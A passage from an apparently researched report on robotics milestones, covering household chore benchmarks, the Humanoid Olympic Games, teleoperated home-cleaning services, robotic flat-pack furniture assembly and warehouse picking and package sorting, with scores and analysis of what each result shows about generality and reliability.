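- *Robustness*: something changes while it works. For example, somebody moves the coffee machine while the robot is pouring beans into it.

The table compares the best vision-language-action model working alone, a coding agent (OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra) that controlled the robot by writing programs, and a combination of the two. Each system attempted 30 versions of each task. The scores run from 0 to 100 and are not success rates, since most include credit for partial progress.

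| Ability | InternVLA-A1.5 alone | Codex alone | Codex with InternVLA-A1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 11.3 | 32.4 | 42.5 |
| Task discovery | 0.7 | 35.2 | 37.2 |
| Context reasoning | 10.8 | 38.3 | 73.3 |
| Failure recovery | 23.2 | 22.0 | 38.6 |
| Robustness | 44.2 | 27.1 | 50.8 |
| Average of the five | 18.0 | 31.0 | 48.5 |
| Scenarios without a task list | 1.0 | 8.4 | 15.4 |

The combination worked best because each part made up for a weakness in the other. For example, the coding agent could bring the gripper close to an object and then let the learned model grasp it. But even this system scored only 15.4 on the scenarios without a task list, which are the closest to what a family would want.

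The learned model on its own spent 88 percent of its time in those scenarios idle or repeating movements that achieved nothing. The agents usually chose sensible tasks but then got stuck on one and kept retrying until time ran out. When Mao and colleagues let Codex, a coding agent, improve its own control programs over ten rounds, its average rose from 31.0 to 42.3.

Mao and colleagues also ran three systems on a physical robot, the AgiBot G1, in the home they had reconstructed. On a matched set of tasks, Codex's average fell from 34.2 in simulation to 31.9 in reality, InternVLA-A1.5's from 17.8 to 13.5, and OpenWAM-Alpha's from 8.5 to 8.2. The systems ranked in the same order in both settings, which is some evidence that the simulation is a useful guide.

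In the scenarios without a task list, Codex dropped from 8.7 in simulation to 6.0 in the real home, and OpenWAM-Alpha dropped from 2.4 to zero. The combination, which was the best system, was not part of this comparison. The simulation was a copy of this same home, so the comparison tests the simulation's accuracy, not whether a robot could cope in a different home.

### The Humanoid Olympic Games

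Holson's contest uses real robots and much shorter jobs. He published it in September 2025, after being disappointed by a robot games event where machines competed at kickboxing. He thought people cared more about chores.

Holson listed four weaknesses of robots that had learned from demonstrations: no sense of force at the wrist, little control over individual fingers, no sense of touch, and only moderate precision. He then picked chores that he believed would require progress on these weaknesses.

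| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push open a door with a round knob and go through | The same with a self-closing door and a lever handle | Pull open a self-closing door and go through |
| Laundry | Fold a T-shirt that starts inside out | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out, and fasten a button |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Pick the right key from a ring and turn it in a lock |
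| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks | Use a dog poop bag | Peel an orange without tools |
| Wet work | Wet a sponge and wipe a counter | Clean peanut butter off the robot's own hand | Wash a greasy pan in a sink |

To win a medal, a team had to post an uncut, real-time video of a general-purpose robot working without human control. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson did. The pull door is the hardest door because the robot has to keep it from closing while going through. Holson expected the dress shirt to take between 3 and 10 years, because buttons are difficult and few robot hands are strong enough and also small enough to fit inside a sleeve.

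In October 2025, IHMC Robotics won the bronze medal for doors with a time of 18 seconds. On December 22, the company Physical Intelligence published *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), which claimed gold in three of the five events and silver in the other two. Scientific American counted 11 of the 15 challenges as completed. The company describes ten that followed the rules and does not count an orange that its robot peeled with a metal tool, which it calls a rule violation. Scientific American's eleventh is presumably the orange.

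The robot could not attempt the dress shirt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve. In smaller departures from Holson's set-up, the robot picked the keys up from a table instead of having a person drop them into its hand, and some of the robots were fixed in place.

The company did all of this by fine-tuning one existing model, based on its π0.6. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data. After fine-tuning, the model completed the tasks about 52 percent of the time on average, and got 72 percent of the way through them. The company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model with no pretraining on robots, which never completed a task and got 9 percent of the way through on average. This comparison is stronger evidence of generality than the medals, because it shows that earlier training on other tasks made the new ones learnable.

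A medal shows much less about reliability, since one good video is enough to win. A robot that succeeds 52 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

Holson had expected some bronze medals in the first month or two and silver and gold over the following six months. He had thought the hardest tasks would take a year or more. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, but revised his estimate to at least six.

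Holson did not conclude that the robots were ready for homes. He warned that the same robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock, and that each step toward generality seemed to need about ten times as much data. He pointed out that Waymo's cars were driving on roads in 2009 but that he could not buy a ride until 2024.

Physical Intelligence sees the results as a partial answer to Moravec's paradox, which it attributes mostly to missing data. Nobody writes instructions for moving an arm to scrub a pan, because everyone already knows how and hardly anyone could put it into words, so a model can't learn it from the internet. If that is right, physical skills should become easier as robots collect more experience. The 52 percent is consistent with this view, but so far it covers only tasks for which the company collected data.

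In April 2026, a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era peeled an orange without tools 35 percent faster than Physical Intelligence's robot had with a tool, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). It also beat the earlier times for unlocking a door and turning a sock inside out. The dress shirt was then the only gold-medal task in the contest that neither company had managed.

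Holson has since published a harder set of challenges. To win one of the silver medals, a robot has to cook a sunny-side-up egg and put it on a plate. This is a good test because a broken yolk or an overcooked egg can't be fixed, and the robot has to judge when the egg is done.

### Robots in homes they had not seen

The contest teams chose where to do their tasks, so π0.5, an earlier model from the company Physical Intelligence, is better evidence of how well robots work in new places. According to Rivière and Denain, the company trained it on data from about 104 homes and then tested it in other homes. It put things away, moved clothes into laundry baskets and made beds. It performed nearly as well as a version that had trained in the test homes.

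If practicing in the test home barely improves the results, unfamiliarity with the home is not the main cause of the remaining failures. The robot still often failed on the first try, so its basic skill at the chores was probably the larger weakness.

"Unseen" applied to the rooms and to particular objects. Training had included the same kind of robot body and the same types of chore, with other beds and other laundry. Rivière and Denain also note that the company did not claim that the greasy-pan cleaning it demonstrated would transfer to new homes. A newer version, π0.6, folded 50 items it had not seen before in a new home, but folding was already one of its skills.

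Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, has since reported a larger test. Its Helix 2.5 software succeeded 56 percent of the time across 30 unfamiliar homes in September 2026, according to *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (Hart, 2026). It succeeded 67 percent of the time at making beds but only 40 percent of the time at tidying toys, possibly because beds are broadly similar from one home to another, while toys vary in shape and may be anywhere on the floor.

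### Epoch AI's verdicts on household chores

Rivière and Denain's February 2026 assessment covers six household chores. Nobody had reached the pilot stage with any of them.

| Chore | Verdict | What robots had done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Grilled meat; made an omelet and a peanut butter sandwich | A complete pasta dish or salad; learning new recipes from a few demonstrations |
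| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Loaded dishwashers, washed a pan, wiped counters | One robot doing the whole kitchen |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Carried a bag out of a building; dropped one into an outdoor bin | Removing the bag from an indoor bin and closing it |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Picked up a can, went to the plant and poured | Pouring without spills; new plants and places |
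| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Folded T-shirts and shorts 95 percent of the time, harder items such as jeans 75 percent | Commercial use with the full range of clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Put items away and made beds in new homes | Reliable success on the first try |

Even in the most impressive cooking demonstrations, people had already peeled and cut the ingredients.

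Laundry is easier for robots when the items are all alike. DYNA Robotics, whose robot had folded napkins continuously for 24 hours in a test, also folded more than 200,000 towels for 10 commercial clients in three months, and 99 percent of them were acceptable. Household laundry is much more varied, and π0.6 could fold shirts only if somebody had buttoned them first.

These verdicts are ten months old, a long time in this field, and gains in the BEHAVIOR Challenge suggest that some may now be too harsh. In August 2026, robots at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing competed to make beds, serve drinks and tidy rooms. The Business Times' *‘My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix’* described one that paused while hanging laundry to collect a package at the door, then went back to the laundry. Resuming an interrupted job is useful in a home, but a convention hall lacks most of what makes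 homes difficult for robots.

### Paid services and home trials

By late 2026, people in San Francisco could pay for a humanoid robot to clean their homes. In nearly every case that reports describe in detail, a person was controlling the robot.

The startup Tau Robotics began offering cleaning by humanoid robots to selected applicants in the summer, at $30 an hour (ABC News, *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots*, 2026). It usually sends two robots, and a person at a central location operates each one with some help from AI (Maxam, *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, 2026). Tau admits that its robots are slower and less capable than a human cleaner (ekriti.gr, *Ανθρωποειδή ρομπότ καθαρίζουν σπίτια με 26 ευρώ την ώρα*).

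Tau Robotics' home-cleaning service in San Francisco is still small. TecnoAndroid's *Tau Robotics, umanoidi che puliscono casa gratis a San Francisco* reports eight robots with about 160 hours of work and nearly 100 cleanings. It describes the recurring service as free in exchange for video of the home, which Tau uses to train its models. Customers can't switch the cameras off during a visit. Maxam gives the price as $30 an hour, so the terms may vary between customers. The recordings are probably worth more to the company than the fees, because each cleaning produces demonstrations from a real home.

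Tau's service also provides a rough human-teleoperator baseline. A MarketWatch journalist tried two of the robots in October 2026 and found them fairly good at vacuuming, dusting and washing floors, but much worse at loading a dishwasher (Kurir's *Počelo je, snimci obilaze svet* summarized the test). The operators' difficulty suggests that the problem lies in the robot's hands or the remote controls, so better software alone might not solve it. People can already vacuum fairly well through this robot, so the remaining step for that task is to replace the operator.

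Other services disclose less. Gatsby, which launched in San Francisco in May 2026, charges $150 per cleaning and uses other companies' robots, according to Hart. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices, but told Rivière and Denain's readers only that many unusual situations needed a remote operator. The number of interventions per hour would be more useful.

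In China, Hubei Giga World Robot announced in June 2026 that it would lend 100 humanoids to ordinary households for free, starting in the third quarter. Its promotional video shows the robot making the bed, cooking tomatoes and eggs, cleaning the toilet and folding clothes. *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports the company's claim that the robot could adapt to different layouts and keep working when people disturbed it. The announcement and video came before the trial, so they don't include its results. A trial of this size could be very informative if the company reports every attempt, including how often someone had to help.

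### One home and many homes

A pass in one home shows that a robot can do the chore in that home. Whether it shows more depends on how the robot's failures are spread across homes. Suppose two robots each make the bed successfully 56 percent of the time on average. Robot A succeeds every time in 56 percent of homes and never in the others, while Robot B has a 56 percent chance of success on each attempt in any home.

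Suppose Robot A always succeeds in 56 percent of homes and always fails in the rest, while Robot B has a 56 percent chance of success on each attempt in any home. A single attempt in one home can't distinguish them. Ten attempts in one home could be misleading, because Robot A might succeed every time and look reliable, although it would fail in 44 percent of homes. Three attempts in each of 30 homes would separate them. Robot A would give the same result all three times in every home, while Robot B would do so in only about 8 of the 30.

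The difference matters to buyers because a family could try Robot A for a day and keep it if it worked, while Robot B would disappoint everyone about equally. An average across many homes, such as Figure's 56 percent, could describe either kind of robot, so buyers also need the company to publish the results for each home.

If a robot passed in dozens of randomly chosen homes, with the families' own belongings and no operator, that would be good evidence that its skill transfers to new places. It would be weaker evidence that the robot could do new chores, since Gao and colleagues found that coping with one kind of change is a poor predictor of coping with another. To test the robot on new chores, the families would have to choose extra ones on the spot, as in the stricter version of the coffee test.

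The testers should also record what happens when the robot fails. A half-made bed is a minor nuisance, but a robot that breaks a glass or leaves a pan on a hot stove once in 100 attempts may be unacceptable in a home.

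## Assembling flat-pack furniture

Assembling flat-pack furniture is in some ways easier for a robot than other household work, because the parts are rigid, the holes are already drilled, and the box contains instructions. But the robot still has to follow those instructions through a long series of precise steps, and a mistake in one step may not show until much later.

### Where the test came from

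A 2024 version of Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* credits "the Ikea test", also called the Flat Pack Furniture Test, to Gary Marcus. An AI must look over the contents of an IKEA box, including the manual, and then use a robot to build the product without mistakes.

The idea of testing AI with flat-pack furniture came out of the January 2015 meeting in Austin about replacing the Turing test. Marcus, who helped organize the meeting, described the "Ikea test" that week in Vice's *The Plan to Replace the Turing Test with a Turing Olympics* as one of several challenges under consideration. But *Am I Human?* (Marcus, 2017) credits Charles Ortiz with the Construction Challenge, a test from the same meeting in which robots build things, and illustrates it with IKEA furniture. *Beyond the Turing Test* (Marcus, Rossi and Veloso, 2016) also credits Ortiz. It seems that Ortiz worked out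 the test and Marcus made the furniture version famous.

Ortiz's proposal also had an exploration track, in which a robot would use toy blocks, without a manual, to build a wall, then a house, then a garage attached to the house. Popular accounts usually leave out this half of the proposal, although it requires more originality than assembling furniture.

The versions differ in how much the robot has to do. Marcus told Vice that the contest might start in simulation, but the ultimate winner would need a real robot and real objects. He also suggested grading machines against a child, an average person or an expert. In the version Nautilus described, the robot reads the instructions, picks the right piece and holds it in position while a human teammate turns the screw, so the robot never has to use a tool.

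None of these versions limits the time or the number of attempts, or rules out practice on the same product. The model-car task on Metaculus has the same weakness.

### Building a bookcase

Suppose a robot has to build a small bookcase with two side panels, a top, a base, three shelves and a thin back panel that slides into a groove. The box also contains a bag of screws and wooden pins.

The robot starts with the manual, which is nearly all pictures. *Retrieval-Augmented Robots via Retrieve-Reason-Act* (2026) uses a dataset of 102 IKEA products with manuals of up to 24 pages. The products have 754 parts and 1,131 connections in total, or about 7 parts and 11 connections each. A system that got each connection right 95 percent of the time would produce a completely correct plan for an average product only about 57 percent of the time.

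Next, the robot has to match the drawings to the parts on the floor. The two side panels may be mirror images that differ only in which edge has the groove.

The manual gives the order of assembly, but the robot still has to decide details such as where to lay the parts, which hand will hold what, and when to turn the half-built bookcase over. *AssemblyLens* (2026), a study of how blind and low-vision people assemble furniture, describes a system for human-robot teams that plans these extra actions, including supporting parts and changing tools. Everything up to this point mainly tests planning, and a tester could check most of it without a robot by asking for a written plan.

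Fixing a shelf to a side panel takes planning and touch. One hand has to keep the panel upright while the other brings in the shelf. If the first hand's grip is too loose, the panel falls over, and if it is too stiff, the pins may jam.

A robot inserts a pin mostly by touch, because the camera's estimate of the hole's position may be off by a millimeter or two and the pin hides the hole as it gets close. A common method is to press the tip lightly against the wood and slide it in a small spiral until it drops into the hole. The robot then pushes while letting its arm give a little sideways, so that the pin can straighten. To drive a screw, the robot has to press steadily and detect when to stop, because overtightening can strip the hole.

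If a robot installs one side panel of a bookcase back to front at the beginning, the shelves may still fit. The mistake then shows only at the end, when the back panel won't slide in because one of the grooves that should hold it is at the front. The robot first detects the problem by touch, as unexpected resistance. A robot that can only retry its latest step will keep pushing the back panel. To fix the mistake, it has to work out that the resistance comes from something it did 20 steps earlier, then take the bookcase apart.

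### The chair in Singapore

Robots were assembling simple IKEA products well before today's robot foundation models existed. In 2013, Ross Knepper and colleagues at MIT built IkeaBot, a team of robots that assembled a LACK side table in about ten minutes. According to *AssemblyLens*, IkeaBot inferred its assembly plan from the geometry of the parts.

In the better-known case, Francisco Suárez-Ruiz, Xian Zhou and Quang-Cuong Pham of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore reported in *Science Robotics* in 2018 that two robot arms had assembled the frame of a STEFAN chair. The system used mostly standard equipment, with a 3D camera to locate the parts and force sensors at the arms' wrists. The software took about 11 minutes to plan the movements, and the assembly took just under 9.

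Inserting the wooden pins had been the hard part. Lulu Chang, covering an earlier stage of the project for Digital Trends, described the robots struggling to get a single pin into a pre-drilled hole. They solved the problem by touch. Knepper, quoted by Greenemeier in *I(KEA), Robot*, said that his own robots had used vision to get a peg into a hole, while the Singapore robots felt whether it had gone in.

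Engineers gave the robots the order of assembly, and software planned the arm movements to avoid collisions. The robots did not read the manual, so on a strict reading they skipped the part of the flat-pack test that concerns instructions. They would have passed if judged only by the result, which was an assembled frame.

The Singapore chair is probably the clearest example of a physical milestone that provides little evidence of generality. The robots' skill at inserting pins could be useful elsewhere, and the team meant the system to be reprogrammable for other jobs, but a person would have to do the reprogramming. The engineers supplied most of the general intelligence in the project, and the software could not have used the manual for a side table to plan its assembly.

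The result drew more public attention than it merited. The Economist's *IKEA furniture and the limits of AI*, a tongue-in-cheek editorial, gave the feat yet another name, "the Kamprad test", after IKEA's founder. Knepper offered a more useful standard, telling Greenemeier that the dream was one robot system that could assemble IKEA's entire catalog and that "we're not there yet."

### From pictures to plans

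Researchers have since worked on the part that the Singapore engineers did by hand. According to *Hate Assembling IKEA Furniture?* (Corbett, 2019), the company Vicarious programmed a robot in 2019 to interpret visual instructions and build things from them.

More recent systems start from real furniture manuals. *AssemblyLens* describes two of them. Manual-PA uses the diagrams to predict the order of assembly and the position and angle of each part. Manual2Skill turns the pictures into a hierarchy of subassemblies, estimates where the parts are and plans the robot's movements. A follow-up, *Manual2Skill++* (2025), focuses on connectors, the pins and screws that hold the parts together, because a drawing of a finished joint doesn't show how to make it.

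These systems usually get help that a customer would not. *Retrieval-Augmented Robots via Retrieve-Reason-Act* uses a dataset that includes a 3D model of every part, and it gives the language model a labeled picture of all the parts. Matching the labels to the drawings was still a key difficulty.

To notice mistakes, a system must also follow an assembly as it happens. *Flat-Pack Bench* (Chetan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions about videos of people assembling furniture, such as which connection happened first. People answered more than 94 percent correctly, and the best of about two dozen AI systems managed about 41 percent, according to 101.5 The Fox's *AI Is Worse Than Humans At Putting Furniture Together*. That headline overstates the result, because the systems answered questions and didn't assemble anything. The systems included GPT-5, released in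 2025, so the scores may not describe the best models of late 2026.

### Full-size furniture in 2026

Other researchers have concentrated on the movements. FurnitureBench, published in 2023, gives laboratories a standard set of furniture that they can 3D-print themselves, along with more than 5,000 recorded demonstrations. Because everyone uses the same parts, researchers can compare methods. The drawback is that the furniture is toy-sized, so a robot can pick up a table leg with one gripper.

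Ma, Yang and colleagues moved to full-size IKEA products in July 2026 with *FurnitureVLA*. They used two robot arms at a table to work on the LACK side table, the KALLAX shelf and the IVAR chair. The chair takes seven stages and about 25 actions, including one in which both arms lift the half-built frame and turn it upright.

The software was a version of π0.5, the model that had tidied bedrooms in unfamiliar homes. Without further training, it never finished assembling any of the three products. Ma and colleagues then used a planning program to generate 500 demonstrations of each product and fine-tuned the model on them in simulation.

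Two ways of training were compared. In one, the model learned each assembly as a single long task. In the other, it learned the stages separately and also predicted a number that rose from 0 to 1 as each stage progressed. When the number passed 0.95, the robot moved on to the next stage. Each stage ended only after the arms had let go and backed away, because small errors matter less when the robot isn't touching anything.

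| Product | Stages | Success, one long job | Success, separate stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACK side table | 4 | 91% | 98% |
| KALLAX shelf | 4 | 11% | 85% |
| IVAR chair | 7 | 41% | 56% |

Each figure comes from 100 simulated attempts. The shelf gained the most, probably because its panels are large and heavy, which makes the arms more likely to drift into awkward positions while carrying them. Removing the camera behind the table cut the average success rate from 80 to 47 percent, so seeing around large parts may be much of the difficulty.

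Ma and colleagues tested only the chair on real robots, after collecting 100 demonstrations by remote control. The robots succeeded in 6 of 15 attempts, or 40 percent. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 20 to 64 percent. When the researchers set up each stage correctly and tested it alone, the robots succeeded 67 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the stage. The researchers concluded that failures accumulated over the job rather than coming from one impossible step.

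In several attempts the robot corrected itself. It once opened its gripper and took a better hold of the seat panel, and it made small adjustments to line up the chair's side frame. Ma and colleagues attribute these corrections to similar ones in the demonstrations, so they are weaker evidence of understanding than corrections the robot had never been shown.

The biggest simplification was replacing the screws with magnets. A part 1 centimeter out of place would still snap into position, but one 1.5 centimeters out, or tilted by 10 degrees, would fall off. Wooden pins need much more precise alignment. The Singapore robots inserted real pins in 2018. The 2026 robots learned most of their movements from examples, but they avoided the pin insertion that made the Singapore chair hard.

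The new system is more general in one respect, since a single model learned all three products in simulation. But it was trained on hundreds of demonstrations of each, and it followed short sentences written by the researchers instead of a manual. With a quarter of the demonstrations, average success fell from 80 to 50 percent. A fourth product would presumably need its own demonstrations.

### Epoch AI's verdict

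Rivière and Denain fix most of the omissions in the original test. In their version, a robot must assemble a piece of IKEA furniture comparable to the NORDKISA dressing table, without human control and in at most four times as long as an average person. The robot must not have trained on the model it builds, and the finished piece must be sound enough for normal use. If a person needs an hour and a half, the robot has six hours, so speed shouldn't be the main obstacle.

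A February 2026 assessment rated flat-pack furniture assembly "early research stage", its lowest category. The closest demonstration it found was a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, that held planks in position for a simple shelf while a person drove all the screws. The robot worked with only one type of plank, and the final plank had purpose-built handles to make it easier to grip. The assessment found no sign that the robot could build anything else.

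Their assessment leaves out the Singapore chair, presumably because they excluded robots that follow scripted routines. Their rules reward learning, so a robot that held planks counted for more than one that had completed a chair frame eight years earlier. That seems right for a measure of general ability, though the Singapore robots might be more useful in a furniture factory.

Rivière and Denain gave the task its low rating because nobody had shown a robot using tools or handling varied parts. Ma and colleagues' robots have since handled rails, panels and frames of several shapes and sometimes completed a whole chair, which weakens the second reason. A generous judge might now move the task up one stage, to "significant limits in lab".

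The full task still looks far off. Ma and colleagues' robots used no tools and had trained on the chair they built. Their arms were fixed to a table, which limits the size of the furniture. The systems that read manuals are the most likely way to handle unfamiliar furniture, but they still have to be combined with a robot that can turn a screw.

A pass would be good evidence that a robot can follow an unfamiliar plan with unfamiliar rigid parts. It would be much weaker evidence about cooking or laundry, where nobody supplies a diagram and the materials change shape. Testers could prevent practice by choosing a product that went on sale after the developers froze the software.

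### Cables, keys and shoelaces

Rivière and Denain also assessed two kinds of precise work that furniture assembly depends on. One was connecting cables inside a desktop computer. The robot must attach at least three types, including a power cable, and the computer must then start and work normally. The other was picking up a small object that is new to the robot, such as a key or a straw, and inserting it where it belongs.

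They rated both "significant limits in lab" in February 2026. The table shows the main results behind those verdicts.

| Task | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Four types of computer connector, including USB and HDMI | 100% success | 27 seconds each; the connectors were rigid |
| Connectors on battery packs, by humanoids at the battery maker CATL | 99% reliable at human speed, according to the company | Easy-to-reach ports, one product |
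| Earphones into a charging case, by SkildAI | Turned them the right way and corrected mistakes | Magnets probably helped; at least three times slower than a person |
| Laces through a shoe's eyelets, by ByteDance | 83% success | About five times slower than a person; no other shoes shown |
| Lacing shoes, by Google DeepMind | 70% on an easy version, 40% on a messy one | 2,000 and 3,000 demonstrations |

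The battery result is the most impressive if the company's figure is accurate, because cables twist and sag as the robot moves them. But no robot had tried the whole computer task, where the robot's hand has to fit inside a cramped case and the cable may block the camera's view.

The key-turning demonstration in the Olympics video from the company Physical Intelligence had a similar weakness. The robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which Rivière and Denain took as a sign that it had trained on those particular locks.

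In June 2026, Nvidia reported a result on computer assembly from a project called ENPIRE. It gave eight AI agents access to a group of robots and some computing power, and told them to solve the task as quickly as possible and without errors. Rambler's *Роботы Nvidia научились сами устанавливать видеокарты в материнские платы* reports that the agents read articles online, compared notes and had the robots practice by trial and error. One robot picked up a graphics card and passed it to another, which inserted it into a motherboard. The robots also learned to sort small metal pins and trim plastic ties.

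A graphics card is rigid, so this doesn't settle the problem of loose cables in a tight space. The more important change may be that agents did the engineering. In Singapore, people spent years getting two arms to build one chair. If agents can do that work for each new product, a robot system could become more general even if none of its skills transferred, because teaching it the next job would take little human effort. It would then be unclear whether to credit the robot or the agents, a question that didn't arise with the flat-pack test.

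## Warehouse picking and package handling

Picking an item in a warehouse takes a few seconds, while building a chair is one long job with a handful of parts. But a picking robot has to repeat the task thousands of times a day, often with products it has never handled. Picking is also unusual among the physical milestones because companies already use robots for it commercially.

### The job and how to score it

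Suppose a customer orders a bag of sweets. In an Amazon warehouse, a wheeled robot brings over a pod, a fabric bookcase whose compartments are about a foot square and hold up to ten items on average. A picking robot then has to:

1. Find the bag among the other items, perhaps with only a corner visible.
2. Choose where and how to hold it. A suction cup grips most flat surfaces, but it can pull a box apart or crease a book by its cover.
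3. Lift it out without crushing it or dragging its neighbors along.
4. Check that it has the right item, and only one.
5. Place it in a container or on a conveyor.

Putting new stock away, which warehouses call stowing, is roughly the reverse. The robot often has to push other items aside to make room.

The usual measure of speed is picks per hour, which depends heavily on what the robot is picking. *Pickalo* (2026) describes a low-cost system that reached a median of 600 picks an hour with a 97 percent success rate. But each bin held about 350 copies of the same object, so the system never had to identify which object it was picking.

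The success rate also doesn't show how serious each failure is. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025), which reports tests of Amazon's suction robots, explains that a failed pick matters little if the item stays undamaged in its container, because the robot can try again. If the robot drops an item on the floor, a person may have to fetch it. Picking up two items at once causes errors later in the process, and somebody has to replace a damaged item.

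Warehouses therefore also count drops, damage and the share of items that the robot passes to a person. That share matters because a robot can improve all its other scores by skipping difficult items. If it attempts 75 percent of items and succeeds with 99 percent of those, it handles only about 74 percent of all items successfully.

### The Amazon Picking Challenge

Amazon ran a public contest on warehouse picking from 2015 to 2017. In the first year, a robot had 20 minutes to pick twelve target items from a warehouse shelf with no human control, according to *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016).

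The 2016 contest had separate picking and stowing events, and a team from Delft won both. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) reports a stowing score of 214 points, against 186 for the runner-up. The robot put away 11 of 12 items and dropped the other. Picking was much harder, and Delft tied with another team, PFN, on 105 points. Delft won because it made its first pick after 30 seconds, against 67 for PFN. The top ten teams' average picking score was 38 percent higher than in 2015, even though the bins were more cluttered.

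A low-cost robot called Cartman won the 2017 Amazon Robotics Challenge. According to *Cartman* (2017), the top five teams in the final stowed items at about the same rate but differed in picking. Many teams gave up early because the items left after the easy ones were harder to see. Cartman kept checking for misidentified items and missed grasps, and it moved other items aside to uncover the last one. It was the only robot to pick every ordered item that was available.

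Working in a warehouse is much harder for a robot than the contest was. In *Stow*, a paper from Amazon's robotics division, Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025) note that the contest used tens of item types, while a warehouse holds more than a million. New products arrive constantly, often without accurate information about their shape or softness. A warehouse robot also has to pack items densely, keep them visible and avoid breaking them.

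### Vulcan and its sense of touch

In May 2025, Amazon introduced Vulcan, a picking and stowing robot that it calls its first with a sense of touch. Vulcan picks items using an arm with a suction cup, while a camera checks that nothing else comes with them. It stows items using a tool that resembles a ruler attached to a hair straightener, with sensors that measure how hard it is pushing.

Hudson and colleagues describe what appears to be the same stowing machine in much more detail:

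1. A person checks each arriving item, removes unsuitable ones such as liquids, and puts the rest on a conveyor. One person feeds three robot stations.
2. Each station keeps up to 32 items waiting in a wall of slots.
3. When a pod arrives, cameras photograph it. Software that has learned to see past the elastic bands across the compartments estimates how much room the robot could make in each one.
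4. Another program chooses an item, a compartment and a way of inserting it, weighing the chance of success against the time it would take.
5. A separate robot pulls the bands aside.
6. The stowing arm pushes the existing items over with a thin metal plank, feels how much space it has made, and feeds the new item in on small conveyor belts built into its gripper.

From camera images alone, the software underestimated the available space by 36 millimeters on average. Adding touch data from the arm brought the average error close to zero. Individual estimates remained rough, since the standard deviation fell only from 40 millimeters to 34.

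The researchers then had people label the results of the robots' latest 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse.

| Result | All attempts | Inserting into free space | Pushing items aside first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item stowed correctly | 85.9% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Item still in the gripper, to try again | 9.3% | 5.7% | 23.7% |
| Dropped item, damage or other defect | 4.8% | 3.6% | 9.7% |

Damage alone occurred in 0.24 percent of attempts. In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. If the error rates were similar that month, each robot dropped about ten items an hour and damaged one roughly every hour and a half. We would need to know how many items people drop and damage to judge how bad that is.

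The success rate is also higher because the software can match any of 32 waiting items with any of up to 52 compartments, so it can leave an awkward item for a roomier pod. A robot filling an order has to pick the item the customer bought, so high success at stowing doesn't guarantee equal success at picking.

Amazon says Vulcan can handle about 75 percent of the types of item in its warehouses and asks a person for help with the rest. The company initially used it mainly for the top rows of the pods, which people need a stepladder to reach. According to Fortune (2025), in May 2025 one Vulcan was working in Spokane, Washington, another was being tested at picking in Hamburg, and Amazon planned to install more in 2026.

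### Stretch and the 99 percent figure

Boston Dynamics' Stretch robot does a simpler and heavier job, unloading cardboard boxes from shipping containers onto a conveyor. Rivière and Denain estimated its price at $300,000 to $500,000 and thought it worked faster than people at sites such as Gap's warehouses. An employee has to bring it to the right container, and it works on its own only while unloading.

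A February 2026 assessment gave picking items of varying fragility and weight its highest rating, "production deployment". It defined the task as requiring more than 99 percent reliability and estimated, based on interviews with roboticists, that warehouse robots achieve this, and possibly 99.9 percent.

A robot that makes 250 attempts an hour for 20 hours a day would fail 50 times a day at a 99 percent success rate and five times a day at 99.9 percent.

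Amazon's published results support the 99 percent figure only if failure means damaging something. If dropping an item also counts, the stowing robot was well below 99 percent in 2025. Picking may be more reliable, and the robots may have improved since.

The rating also depends on two quite different robots. Vulcan handles varied objects but was officially still in a test phase a year before the assessment, while Stretch was fully on sale but moves only boxes. Each met only part of the description, so the rating seems slightly generous for any single robot.

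### Figure's package sorters

Sorting packages is easier in one respect, because the robot doesn't have to find a particular item. It takes whichever package comes next, turns it so the barcode faces down, and puts it on a conveyor.

Rivière and Denain rated this task "validated in lab", mainly because of an uncut one-hour video from Figure. The robot handled boxes briskly and plastic mailers more gently, with a claimed accuracy of 95 percent. They judged the robot about four times slower than an average worker and knew of no robot doing the job in a real warehouse.

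The speed estimate is hard to reconcile with the company's own figures. In 2025, Figure's *Scaling Helix* reported an average of 4.05 seconds per package. A worker four times as fast would need about one second, which seems implausible for turning over a parcel. The company's accuracy claim comes from a slightly slower speed, 4.31 seconds per package, at which the robot placed 94.4 percent of barcodes correctly. At 4.05 seconds, it placed "above 92%" correctly. Even at 95 percent accuracy, a robot taking 4.05 seconds per package would leave about 44 unreadable packages an hour.

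Much of the improvement came from more demonstrations. When Figure increased them from 10 to 60 hours, the average time per package fell from 6.84 to 4.31 seconds and the share of misplaced barcodes fell from 11.8 to 5.6 percent. A few extra demonstrations taught the robot to give a package to a person who held out a hand.

*C'est la dernière fois qu'un humain gagnera* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that on May 17, 2026, Figure held a ten-hour contest between its newer robots and an intern, Aimé Gérard, who won by 192 packages. Spider's Web's *Robot za miliardy przegrał z praktykantem. To jest złoto* (2026) gives the totals as 12,924 for Gérard, who took meal and rest breaks, and 12,732 for the robots, or 2.79 and 2.83 seconds per package. The robots had closed most of the gap in speed, but package counts don't show how accurately either side placed the barcodes.

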